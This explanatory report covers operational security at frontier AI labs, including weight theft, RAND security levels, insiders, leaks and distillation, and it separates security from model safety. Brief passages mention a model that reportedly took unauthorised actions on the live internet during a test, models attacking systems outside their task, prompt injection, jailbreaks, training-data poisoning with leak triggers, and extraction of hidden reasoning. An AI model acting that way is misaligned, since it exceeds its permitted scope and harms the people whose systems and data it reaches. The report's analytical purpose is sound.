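# Operational security at AI labs: protecting documents, model weights and releases, and how it differs from model safety

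## What a frontier AI lab has to protect, and from whom

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains models at or near the current limit of what artificial intelligence can do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known examples. Rivals, criminals and foreign governments all want what these companies hold, and some want to tamper with it. Operational security is the set of practices a lab uses to protect its information, systems and release process from unauthorised disclosure, change or disruption.

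The term comes from the American military, where it had a narrower meaning. According to DCMA, the Pentagon's contract management agency, the United States lost aircraft in bombing operations during the Vietnam War because the enemy seemed to know of the raids in advance. The Joint Chiefs of Staff authorised an inquiry, Operation Purple Dragon, which ran from 1966 to 1967. *The National OPSEC Program*, an article in the journal Cryptologic Quarterly, reports that the inquiry team found the usual security and counterintelligence programmes in place but insufficient on their own. Information was reaching the enemy by several routes at every stage from planning to execution. "OPSEC" became the name of a method for finding such leaks. Planners decide which facts matter, ask what an opponent could learn about them just by watching, and then stop those leaks.

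Journalists now use "operational security" for nearly anything a company does to keep its secrets and systems safe. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a late 2026 Reuters story in The Indian Express, applies the term to a hidden recording device, overly broad access to code, and internal tools that, according to current and former insiders, OpenAI did not regularly review for security. This report uses the term in that broad sense from here on.

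### What there is to steal or alter

A lab's most valuable single asset is the file containing a model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has the weights can run the model with suitable hardware and software. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, explains that thieves would target the weights first because they are the end product of expensive computing, data and research. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. *No one is safe* (ProtoThema, 2026) reports that costs for the most powerful models have since reached billions. A thief avoids these costs and needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may themselves reveal, and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token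 is a word or part of one). The thief also avoids the safeguards and monitoring that the developer applies when it sells access to the model. Someone who could alter the weights, rather than copy them, could change what every user of the model receives.

Algorithmic insights are techniques or know-how that materially improve AI systems. They can sit in code, in documents or in a researcher's head. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that stolen weights give a thief one working model, whereas a stolen insight can improve every model he trains afterwards. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of steering a model with people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had obtained it before publication could have made any language model they trained far more usable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms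 alone halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models roughly every eight months. But a training recipe is worth little to a thief without the chips, data and engineers to use it, unless he can sell it to someone who has them.

Source code, the programs a lab writes for training and running its models, contains many of those insights in working form. The Indian Express, citing five people familiar with OpenAI's practices, reported that the company kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI says that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories under strict access controls, and that the shared one holds neither all of its code nor any model weights. An outsider who can read the code also learns where its weak points are, and if he can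 change it, he can run his own instructions inside the lab.

Unpublished documents include research notes, test results, product plans, contracts and many office chat messages. They are easy to overlook because no single one looks valuable. In 2023 an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4. The company said the hacker had reached only the Slack messaging channels that were open to all staff, but even those may contain enough to help a competitor.

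Credentials (passwords, access keys, and the tokens that keep a user logged in) are valuable almost entirely because of the access they give. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July 2026 three of its researchers, with the help of an Anthropic model, broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and from there reached some internal systems, including the shared code repository. OpenAI thanked the researchers for sharing their findings and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

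Customer data includes names, billing details and whatever people type into a chatbot, which can include a business's own secrets. A thief can sell this data or use it to write convincing fraudulent messages to customers. In October 2026, a start-up called Cathedral Systems claimed to have hacked Anthropic and read internal discussions of sensitive model details. Anthropic said the data accessed included business contact details for some customers and partners and a set of basic account records. The public record doesn't show which of these differing accounts is more complete.

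The lab must also protect its release pipeline, which consists of the steps, people and software that turn internal work into something published or deployed. An intruder who can read it can see products before their launch. *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority*, an opinion column in The Cipher Brief, argues that models still in testing are especially attractive to a state such as China because they are likely to have more advanced abilities than anything on sale. The column explains why a state might steal such models but gives no evidence that one has. An intruder who can alter the pipeline is arguably a worse threat, because customers would receive the altered version as the lab's own product. The pipeline can also fail without an intruder, when staff publish something by mistake.

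### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Specialists sort security failures under three headings. The first is confidentiality, which means that only people with permission can read the material. The hacker who took details of GPT-4 from OpenAI's Slack breached confidentiality, whether or not he used what he took.

Integrity means that nobody changes the material without authority, so the lab can trust its own files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how an attacker could slip corrupted examples into a model's training data so that the finished model gathers or leaks the lab's secrets when it encounters a particular trigger. The tampering violates integrity, but its purpose is to breach confidentiality.

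Availability means that systems work when legitimate users need them. Customers usually reach frontier models through an online interface, so an attack that wiped or locked the servers behind it would cut those customers off even if the attacker copied nothing. Such attacks are well established outside AI. RAND cites NotPetya, malicious software that destroyed data at many organisations at an estimated total cost of more than $10 billion.

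Keeping a model secure can conflict with keeping it available. A model on a machine with no outside connection is much harder to steal, but paying customers can't use it. RAND's strictest level of protection ranks security well above availability, which few commercial firms would choose to do.

### Five classes of attacker

How much protection a lab needs depends on who might attack it. RAND divides attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time, money and existing infrastructure behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which describes a system that can withstand it. RAND set the thresholds along a continuum with help from experts it interviewed, and the types of attacker it names for each class are only illustrations.

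| Class | Size of one operation | Typical attackers | What the matching level means |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; hackers who try every door at random | An SL1 system can likely stop amateur attempts. |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; skilled groups on low-priority jobs | An SL2 system can likely stop most opportunistic professionals. |
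| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | An SL3 system can likely stop criminal syndicates and insiders. |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | An SL4 system can likely stop most standard operations by leading cyber powers. |
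| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | An SL5 system could plausibly claim to stop most of those top-priority operations. |

The wording weakens at the top of the scale partly because, as RAND wrote in 2024, SL5 was not yet achievable and reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. The experts RAND consulted also disagreed deeply about the two highest levels, though they largely agreed about the two lowest. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The upper levels are therefore closer to an informed compromise than to a professional consensus.

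The budgets also slightly understate the threat. A state that already has the tools, the listening posts and a stock of undisclosed software flaws pays far less for its next operation than for its first, and RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. A defence that usually stops one such operation may not stop every one in a long series.

Attackers with small budgets do not need much skill. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged several routes to a lab's research secrets feasible even for OC1, including exposed credentials, badly configured systems and careless former employees. These routes work mainly because of the defender's mistakes. AI may also be changing what attackers in each class can do. Hacktron's team of three is much closer in size to OC2 or OC3 than to a state agency. It says it reached OpenAI's main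 code repository with help from a commercially available model.

The Financial Times reported in December 2026 that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below RAND's third security level (SL-3). ProtoThema, which relays the report, attributes the ratings to two unnamed people. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). ProtoThema and The Free Press Journal both draw on the Financial Times article, so they count as one source. But Anthropic had already conceded in its August risk report that its measures would not stop sophisticated insiders or government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, and added that no leading developer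 had reached the level required.

A company probably could not reach that level of security alone. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues that threats from states exceed what any single lab can handle, and calls for governments to share intelligence and money. Several of its authors work for firms that sell AI security services, an interest the paper discloses at length, but RAND's view of SL5 supports the same conclusion.

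RAND's five levels measure only protection against the theft of weights. RAND left integrity and availability out of scope. A separate scale from 2026 covers the theft and leakage of algorithmic insights. A lab could in principle score well on both scales and still be poorly prepared for sabotage.

### Why insiders do not fit on one rung

An insider is an employee, contractor or other person who misuses legitimate access. RAND puts insiders in OC3 with crime syndicates because defending against either takes a comparable investment, but the two otherwise have little in common. The scale mostly ranks attackers by what they can spend to gain access, which an insider already has. A senior researcher with a grievance and no budget can reach things that ten professional hackers might spend months trying to find.

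SL2, low on RAND's scale, does not account for insiders, even though RAND warns that they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. A lab could therefore be well protected against professional hackers and still have no defense against one of its own employees.

RAND's list of ways to reach a model's weights includes bribery, extortion and planting a candidate in a job interview, all of which intelligence agencies are good at. An employee who works for a foreign intelligence service has an insider's access and a state's resources, and so belongs to both OC3 and OC4. An outsider with a stolen login can also pass for an insider, so RAND expects measures against one kind of attacker to help against the other.

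Such cases have begun to reach the courts. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee whom prosecutors had accused of stealing thousands of pages of confidential AI material on behalf of China. In October the US Justice Department charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing described by The Indian Express, the engineer was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture. The claims against the engineer are so far only allegations.

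### Developers that publish their weights

Much of the above assumes a closed-weight developer, which keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers use the model remotely, as Anthropic does with Claude. An open-weight developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download them, run the model on their own hardware and modify it. The Chinese company Moonshot does this with its Kimi models, and OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind also offer open-weight models, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes.

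When a lab publishes a model's weights, it gives up its most valuable secret. RAND observes that securing particular copies of the model then no longer has any value. The weights can also reveal part of how the lab produced them. The lab can still keep its training recipe, data selection methods and customer records private, as well as its next model until the release date. An "open-weight" model isn't necessarily "open source", which means that the developer also publishes the source code.

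If anything, integrity matters more. People download open-weight models from public hubs such as Hugging Face and run them on their own machines, trusting that the file is the one the developer made. An attacker with the developer's publishing credentials, which might take only one stolen password, could replace that file with a doctored version, and the developer could not recall the copies users had already downloaded. Altered versions of open models are common. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", a label for models whose tendency to refuse requests has been removed. A doctored file published under the developer's own name would carry no such warning.

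## What counts as a security failure

A security failure is any disclosure, alteration or loss of availability of a protected asset that its owner did not authorise, whatever the cause. This definition is useful because a rival who reads a lab's secret gains about as much whether the lab lost it to a burglar, a careless employee or a faulty script.

### Building the definition

An incident counts as a security failure only if the asset was protected, meaning that its owner had limited who could read it, change it or switch it off. Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so nobody can leak them, but they are still protected against alteration.

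The asset must then lose confidentiality, integrity or availability. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps a glossary of terms from federal security documents. Most of its definitions of *security incident* describe an event that jeopardises any of these three properties, in some versions only "potentially", or that violates a security policy.

Whether a disclosure or outage counts as a security failure depends on whether the lab authorized it. Taking a model offline for planned maintenance is not a failure, because the lab chose to make it unavailable. If an employee posts a research paper a month before the lab planned to publish it, that is a failure, because the paper was supposed to stay confidential for another month.

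Definitions of a security failure differ on which causes count. Two of the definitions in NIST's *compromise* entry cover "intentional or unintentional disclosure, modification, destruction, or loss". *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), a reference work for writers of internet standards, describes security as freedom from unauthorised access and from "unauthorized or accidental change, destruction, or loss". By both accounts, an engineer who deletes a training dataset by mistake has caused a security failure. Both also count a flood that knocks out a data centre, which is awkward. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by grouping natural disasters and power cuts with attacks as "adverse events" but covering only the cybersecurity ones. The difference rarely matters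 for a lab's secrets, because a flood does not disclose them.

None of these definitions has authority over the others. NIST's *Glossary* warns readers not to treat its definitions as "official" or "preferred", apart from some that it quotes directly from laws and directives. The choice between these definitions therefore has to depend on what each is useful for.

### From weakness to theft

Suppose a lab keeps a training recipe on an internal server that still accepts its default password. The password is a vulnerability, even though the lab has lost nothing so far. NIST's *vulnerability* entry defines the term as a weakness that someone could exploit or, in several versions, trigger by accident. A release script that fails to check which files it is about to publish is also a vulnerability, although no attacker is needed to trigger it.

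If an engineer copies the recipe to a folder that anyone on the internet can open, that is an exposure. IADC's *Exposure*, an entry in a drilling-industry lexicon, uses a US government definition of the term as "the condition of being unprotected, thereby allowing access to information". Other sources define it differently. Shirey uses it only when an unauthorised party actually receives the data, while NIST's *Exposure* entry defines it as the extent to which an organisation is subject to a risk.

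An outsider who guesses the server's password and logs in commits an intrusion. NIST's *intrusion* entry also counts attempts, though the main definition requires an intruder. If the outsider copies the recipe to his own machine, he also commits exfiltration, which OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025), quoting NIST, defines as the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". Either can happen without the other. An intruder may read the recipe on screen without copying it, and an employee authorized to open the file may email it home.

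Shirey defines theft of data as its unauthorised acquisition and use, so theft involves using the data as well as copying it. He also lists "theft of service", the unauthorised use of a system service, which is relevant to some of the distillation cases below. Theft is also a crime, so a claim that a named person committed it remains an allegation until a court decides.

### "Human error, not a security breach"

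In March 2026 Anthropic released a version of Claude Code, its coding tool, that included the tool's source code. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, put the leak at around 500,000 lines across roughly 1,900 files. The leaked code was the software around the model, which provides instructions for using other programs and sets limits on the model's behaviour. It did not include model weights. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "This was a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach."

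The argument is that a security breach requires someone to break in, and nobody broke in, so there was no breach.

The claim that nobody broke in seems right. Nolan asked Roy Paz of the security firm LayerX about the leak, and he also thought it looked like human error. Paz suspected that someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards, but Anthropic replied that nobody had bypassed them. Anthropic's version isn't obviously more reassuring, because it implies that the normal safeguards failed to stop the release of half a million lines.

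The answer then depends on whether a breach requires an intruder. Anthropic's usage has some support in how professionals use the term. Nelson and colleagues give seven examples of a cybersecurity incident, and each begins with an attacker, although the definition they give doesn't require one.

But other definitions of "breach" are broader. SNIA, a trade association for data storage, quotes an international standard under which accidental disclosure of protected data counts as a breach. All three definitions in NIST's *breach* entry include "loss of control" and "unauthorized disclosure". If a breach means a loss of confidentiality, Anthropic's statement is wrong, because strangers could read code that the company had meant to keep private. A disclosure caused by human error is still a breach under that definition.

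A more charitable reading is that the spokesperson used "breach" to mean a leak of personal data. Two of NIST's three definitions apply only to personal information, and the spokesperson also said that the leak had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. On that reading, the statement is correct whether or not there was an intruder. Only NIST's broadest definition, which covers any "sensitive information", would include source code. Laws add further definitions.

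The narrow usage is useful for a customer's most urgent questions, which are whether an attacker may still be inside and whether to change passwords. The broad usage is better for working out what outsiders now know. Paz worried that the code could reveal non-public details of how Anthropic's systems work, which might help people trying to get around its safeguards. The broad usage is also better for counting failures. Days before the March leak, Anthropic had left close to 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft announcement of an unreleased model, and in February 2025 an early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in a similar way. A count of intrusions would include none of these three episodes. The March leak was a security failure but not an intrusion, and saying so would have misled nobody.

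### Cases that strain the definition

Suppose the engineer who put the recipe in a public folder on Friday removes it on Monday, and the server's records show no visitors. By Shirey's definition, there was no exposure, because nobody received the data. But he also defines a "security compromise", which includes a resource that is only "potentially exposed" to unauthorised access, and NIST's widest definition of a breach requires only "potential access". The wider definitions suit a lab better, because it lost control of the recipe on Friday and it was a matter of luck whether anyone found it. Records can also be incomplete, so an empty visitor log doesn't prove that nobody opened the folder.

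Counting potential access as a security failure need not mean counting every unpatched flaw. Shirey rejects a definition of "incident" that includes mere threats, because people commonly expect a threat to have been realised. A workable test is whether a stranger would have to get past some protection. A public folder has none, so the lab has already disclosed whatever is in it. A server with a factory-set password is still only vulnerable, although the line is thin because such a password is very poor protection.

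If a system's owner agreed to a security test beforehand, the testers' access is not a failure, though the flaw they used is a vulnerability that others may have found first. A tester permitted to probe one system becomes an intruder by reading the email in another. OpenAI thanked Hacktron after the July 2026 break-in, but this is little evidence that it had allowed the attempt, since a sensible company might thank the researchers either way.

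A leak by someone authorised to hold the material is easier to classify as a security failure. NIST's definitions of a breach include authorised users who act for an unauthorised purpose. Shirey calls this "misuse" and gives the example of a system administrator who creates an unauthorised account for a friend. Permission covers particular acts, so an engineer who may read the recipe at work isn't necessarily allowed to send it to a recruiter. If she sends it without permission, the lab has suffered a security failure even though there was no intrusion.

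Taken literally, the words "what its owner authorised" let the lab decide whether an employee's disclosure in the public interest counts as a security failure. One version of NIST's definition of an incident, taken from US law, covers putting information or systems in jeopardy only when this is done "without lawful authority". An employee who takes evidence of danger to a regulator, under a law that protects such reports, arguably has that authority whatever the employer thinks. But the same definition also covers any violation of security policy, so a lab could still make the report an incident by writing a strict enough policy. It makes more sense to limit the owner's power, so that a lab cannot withhold a permission that the law gives to someone else. A disclosure that no law protects is a security failure, but the employee may still have been right to make it, and the label does not settle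 whether the lab was right to dismiss them.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers around the world use it. The dispute is about companies that collect a rival's outputs without permission. OpenAI calls this practice "adversarial distillation" in its November 2026 post, *Combatting adversarial distillation*.

Any customer can see a model's answers, but labs normally hide its reasoning traces, the intermediate steps it writes before answering. They do this partly because the traces make better training material than the answers. The traces show abandoned approaches and corrections that the final answer leaves out.

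#### What the companies allege

OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of copying one of its models to build R1, and in June 2026 Anthropic made a similar charge against Alibaba, according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI described an effort in July to extract hidden reasoning through 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users. OpenAI said that people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the effort, but it was not sure that all the operators were a single actor, and it described the attempts as "not necessarily successful". Anthropic alleged in September that Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days and had recovered hidden reasoning from Claude.

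In July, Moonshot denied that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. In October, The Information, citing unnamed people with direct knowledge, reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their newest models. Moonshot, DeepSeek and OpenAI did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*.

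Independent evidence of distillation is more limited. In a study published in August, researchers from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute and two other organisations asked several open-weight models 90 questions. For certain prompts, Kimi K3 wrote text strikingly similar to the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Text from a DeepSeek model and an American model showed no such similarity to Claude's. The researchers said their work "cannot causally establish distillation".

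Some Chinese researchers openly describe distilling OpenAI's models. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, a Romanian summary of a Reuters investigation, cites a 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples, and used those to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. The paper confirms that distillation happens, but it is not evidence of fraudulent accounts or stolen reasoning.

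#### The October finding

On 26 October 2026 the security firm Xint disclosed that hidden reasoning from one OpenAI model could be transferred to another, which then returned it in readable form. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* reports that OpenAI had made changes in August, after the earlier study revealed a related weakness at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but that they did not prevent this kind of transfer. According to Xint, OpenAI confirmed the flaw, fixed it on 23 October and paid a $6,000 bounty.

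Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, wrote that the flaw potentially made distillation cheaper. The word "stolen" in his headline overstates the finding. Xint showed a vulnerability that could have given a thief good training material, but it reported the flaw to OpenAI and did not report training any model on the traces.

The value of that material is uncertain. OpenAI trained one student model on a teacher model's exact reasoning and another on what customers normally see. The first usually did better on cybersecurity tests initially. After further training, it kept its lead only with the largest amount of computing tested, and the second did better with less, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. OpenAI still concludes that protecting the traces may limit the spread of dangerous skills,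 which seems a fair but modest inference.

OpenAI also reports that, in its own automated tests, attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI still acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

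#### Security failure, broken contract or competition

The case for calling distillation a security failure is clearest when it extracts hidden reasoning. OpenAI withholds this reasoning from customers, so anyone who extracts it has broken confidentiality. In describing the July campaign, OpenAI stressed that the operators had not broken its encryption or compromised a database. Like Anthropic's "not a security breach", this does not rule out a security failure, because confidential information can be extracted in other ways.

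Fraudulent accounts also involve a failure of authority, even when they collect only ordinary answers. Shirey's term "theft of service" fits them well because the lab has served people it had not agreed to serve, though it has not lost a secret.

The case for calling it a security failure is much weaker when someone collects ordinary answers through a genuine account. An older internet security glossary, excerpted by the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, lists "inference" as a route to disclosure, in which someone reaches sensitive data indirectly by reasoning from the byproducts of communications. One could argue that a student model infers its teacher's abilities this way, but it learns from the answers the lab sells, not from a byproduct.

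OpenAI mainly argues that distillation is dangerous because a student model can learn its teacher's skill at finding software flaws without inheriting the safeguards that stop the teacher from helping criminals. This may well be true, and it is a good reason to make distillation harder. But it doesn't make distillation a security failure, because a lab that publishes its own weights creates a similar danger without suffering one.

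The contract argument fits ordinary answers better. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop rival models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's are similar. If a customer trains a rival model on the answers, they obtained the answers properly but broke a promise about how they would use them. NIST's definitions of a breach concern personal or sensitive information, and an answer available to any paying customer hardly qualifies. The definitions do include authorised users with unauthorised purposes, but this limit on the type of information keeps them from making every broken term a security failure.

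Defenders of distillation regard it as ordinary competition. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but at talks in Chengdu in July, American officials warned that some practices could infringe intellectual property. Chinese officials replied that distillation was a common technique and said they were willing to act on proven theft. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it "an important principle of how the open source ecosystem works" and warned that restricting it would put the United States at a disadvantage. All sides have interests at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, Meta releases open-weight ones, and Beijing promotes distillation in industry. The competition argument is sound where a developer uses outputs that no contract restricts, but it does not excuse using false accounts or extracting hidden reasoning.

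"Distillation" is therefore too broad a term to classify as a whole. The table applies the definition to six cases. The second, fourth and fifth are hypothetical.

| Case | Asset | Property lost | Cause | Authority | Security failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code leak, March 2026 | Source code | Confidentiality | Human error, according to Anthropic | Anthropic had not authorised disclosure | Yes, without an intrusion |
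| Recipe in a public folder, no known reader | Algorithmic insight | Control over confidentiality | Human error | None for the public | Yes, with no known harm |
| Xint's recovery of hidden reasoning, 2026 | Reasoning traces | Confidentiality, towards the researchers | Software flaw | OpenAI paid a bounty; prior permission is unclear | Not if OpenAI had permitted the test; the flaw was a vulnerability either way |
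| Engineer sends the recipe to a recruiter | Algorithmic insight | Confidentiality | Deliberate misuse of access | Permission to read, not to send | Yes, by an insider |
| Employee reports a danger to a regulator under a protective law | Internal documents | Confidentiality, towards the regulator | Deliberate disclosure | The law permits what the lab forbids | No |
| Alleged distillation of ordinary answers through fraudulent accounts | Access to the model | Control over who uses the service; no secret lost | Deception | None, if the allegation is true | Marginally; also a breach of contract |

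## How security differs from model safety

Model safety means preventing a model from causing harm through what it says or does, whether the harm comes from the model's errors, its aims or a user's misuse. If a chatbot tells a patient to take a dangerous dose of a drug, that is a safety failure, even if no outsider has accessed the lab's files. Anthropic's leak of the Claude Code source code was a security failure in which no model misbehaved.

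Many cases are harder to sort, and a mistake can do harm. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that safety and security often call for different expertise and methods. If a lab sends an incident to the wrong team, that team may not recognize the problem.

The terms "safety" and "security" are not used consistently. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) complain that engineers and policymakers often use them interchangeably, and they cite the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which counts malicious use as a safety problem. In the same year the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Despite its new name, the institute still tests how models behave. In August 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live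 internet during one of its tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### Three places to draw the line

Lin and colleagues distinguish safety, which deals with harm that nobody meant to cause, from security, which deals with deliberate attacks. In their example, one person sends another a message. If noise on the line might garble it, the sender can attach a checksum, a number calculated from the text, which the recipient can recalculate to see whether anything changed. A checksum is useless against someone who alters the message on purpose, because he can calculate a new one to match. The sender then needs a code that depends on a secret key. The example is a good argument for separating safety from security by intent. Attackers, unlike accidents, adapt to defences, so protection that copes well with accidents may be worthless against an attacker.

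Qi and colleagues instead distinguish the two by what is being protected, a criterion this section calls the asset test. In their account, safety addresses the undesirable consequences of AI failures, while security protects particular components, properties or functions of a system. For a lab, this roughly means that security protects what the lab holds, while safety protects everyone else.

The remaining option, the origin test, classifies a failure by where the harm starts. It is a security failure if the harm starts when someone gets access they should not have, and a safety failure if the harm starts with something the model says or does.

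| Case | Intent test | Asset test | Origin test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives an honest user wrong medical advice | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| A lab publishes its own source code by mistake | Neither | Security | Security |
| A user tricks a model into giving dangerous instructions | Security | Both | Safety |
| A thief runs stolen weights without safeguards | Security | Both | Security, then safety |

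#### Accidental publication

Lin and colleagues define AI security as resilience against "intentional attacks" in the presence of "adversarial actors". The Claude Code leak involved neither, so it was not a security failure by their definition. It was not a safety failure either, because they define safety as a property of an AI system, and the leak did not result from anything Claude did. Their distinction based on intent therefore does not cover a lab that leaks its own secrets.

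The same paper quotes another definition of security, from the *International AI Safety Report*, that covers "cyberattacks or leaks of the underlying model's source code". A leak can happen without an attacker, so this definition fits poorly with the paper's own. Its wording can fairly be defended as a way to separate two research fields, since the study of adversaries deserves its own. But a lab that used the paper's definitions to organise its incident log would have no category for half a million lines of leaked code.

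#### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Lin and colleagues class jailbreaks as a security matter because the user sets out to defeat a safeguard. A criminal who simply asks a dangerous question and gets an answer means harm but hasn't attacked anything. If a curious student asks the same question and gets the same answer, it counts as a safety failure under the intent test, although the model, the answer and the fix are the same in both cases. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that misuse is hard to classify.

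Qi and colleagues suggest that their distinction could help explain a dispute about whether jailbreaks matter. Someone concerned with consequences may dismiss a jailbreak that yields only information found in any library, while someone responsible for protecting the safeguard will count the bypass as a failure whatever the model wrote afterwards. The asset test explains why they disagree, but it doesn't classify the jailbreak as solely a safety problem or solely a security problem.

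An ordinary jailbreak is a safety failure under the origin test, because the user had permission to use the model and opened no protected file, and the harm came through the answer. This seems right, since the fix has to be made in the model or the filters around it. The result is less clear when the answer is itself the secret. In the Xint case, the model's output disclosed its hidden reasoning. Prompt injection is similar. An attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, and if the model follows them and hands over private data, its behaviour has allowed the security breach.

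#### Stolen weights

Suppose a thief copies a model's weights, runs them on his own machines without the lab's filters, and asks for help in attacking a hospital's network. Under the intent test, this is purely a security problem, although safety researchers work on whether a model helps with such requests. Under the asset test, it is both a security and a safety problem, because the lab has lost its property and the hospital is in danger.

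Under the origin test, the theft of the file is a security failure, and the model's help to the thief is a safety failure. Separate labels are more useful than a single one because different people at the lab could have prevented each failure. Tampering can also cause a security failure that leads to a safety failure. In 2025, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its chatbot Grok's instructions for unprompted political replies.

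The origin test also has a weakness, because "start" is vague. Every jailbreak starts with a person typing, and with enough effort one can trace most harms back to a person. It is more useful to ask whether a limit on access failed or a limit on the model's behaviour. If both failed, the lab needs to explain each failure.

### Safe but stolen, guarded but harmful

Training a model to behave safely does not prevent someone from copying its weights. An attacker could steal a model that refuses every dangerous request if the server storing it still has a default password.

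In March 2026, attackers stole an access key from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit on publicly available models (METR, 2026). In May, attackers probed its public-facing systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had left open by mistake. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information either time. The models accessed with the stolen key behaved normally, answering whoever held it. METR distinguished these attacks from the question of whether AI agents had hacked anyone during its tests, and said that a first scan had found no evidence that they had.

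A model can also be secure but unsafe. Lin and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that is secure against data breaches but unsafe because of built-in bias. Protecting its weights would not prevent the bias from causing wrong diagnoses. A lab can also find a conduct problem in a model that nobody has stolen or altered, which is reportedly why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Lin and colleagues conclude that neither security nor safety can make up for a lack of the other.

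### Is security a precondition of safety?

Security and safety can fail separately and still depend on each other. Lin and colleagues call security a "prerequisite for safety", while Qi and colleagues say more cautiously that it can "oftentimes" be a precondition. Applied to a frontier lab, the argument needs four premises:

1. A model's good behaviour depends partly on safeguards that someone with enough access can remove.
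2. If security is weak, people who want to remove those safeguards can get that access.
3. Some of those people would use the model to do serious harm.
4. The lab could not undo the loss afterwards.

If all four are true, a lab that cannot keep its model secure cannot keep it safe.

The premise about removable safeguards has the best support. Many safeguards sit outside the weights. For its customers, OpenAI uses filters that block dangerous requests, standing instructions that tell the model to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions. After the incident of July 2026 described below, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks computer systems outside its task. It found that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. A thief who took only the weights would get none of these outside safeguards.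 The hundredfold figure covers one kind of misconduct and compares two of OpenAI's own set-ups, so it doesn't measure what a stolen copy would do. Safeguards trained into the weights would be stolen with them, but a thief could train them out. People have already done this to make thousands of altered models on Hugging Face.

The most capable attackers could get this access, as Anthropic's admission about government-backed hackers shows. It is less certain that amateurs could, since they might get into an office chat system without getting near the weights.

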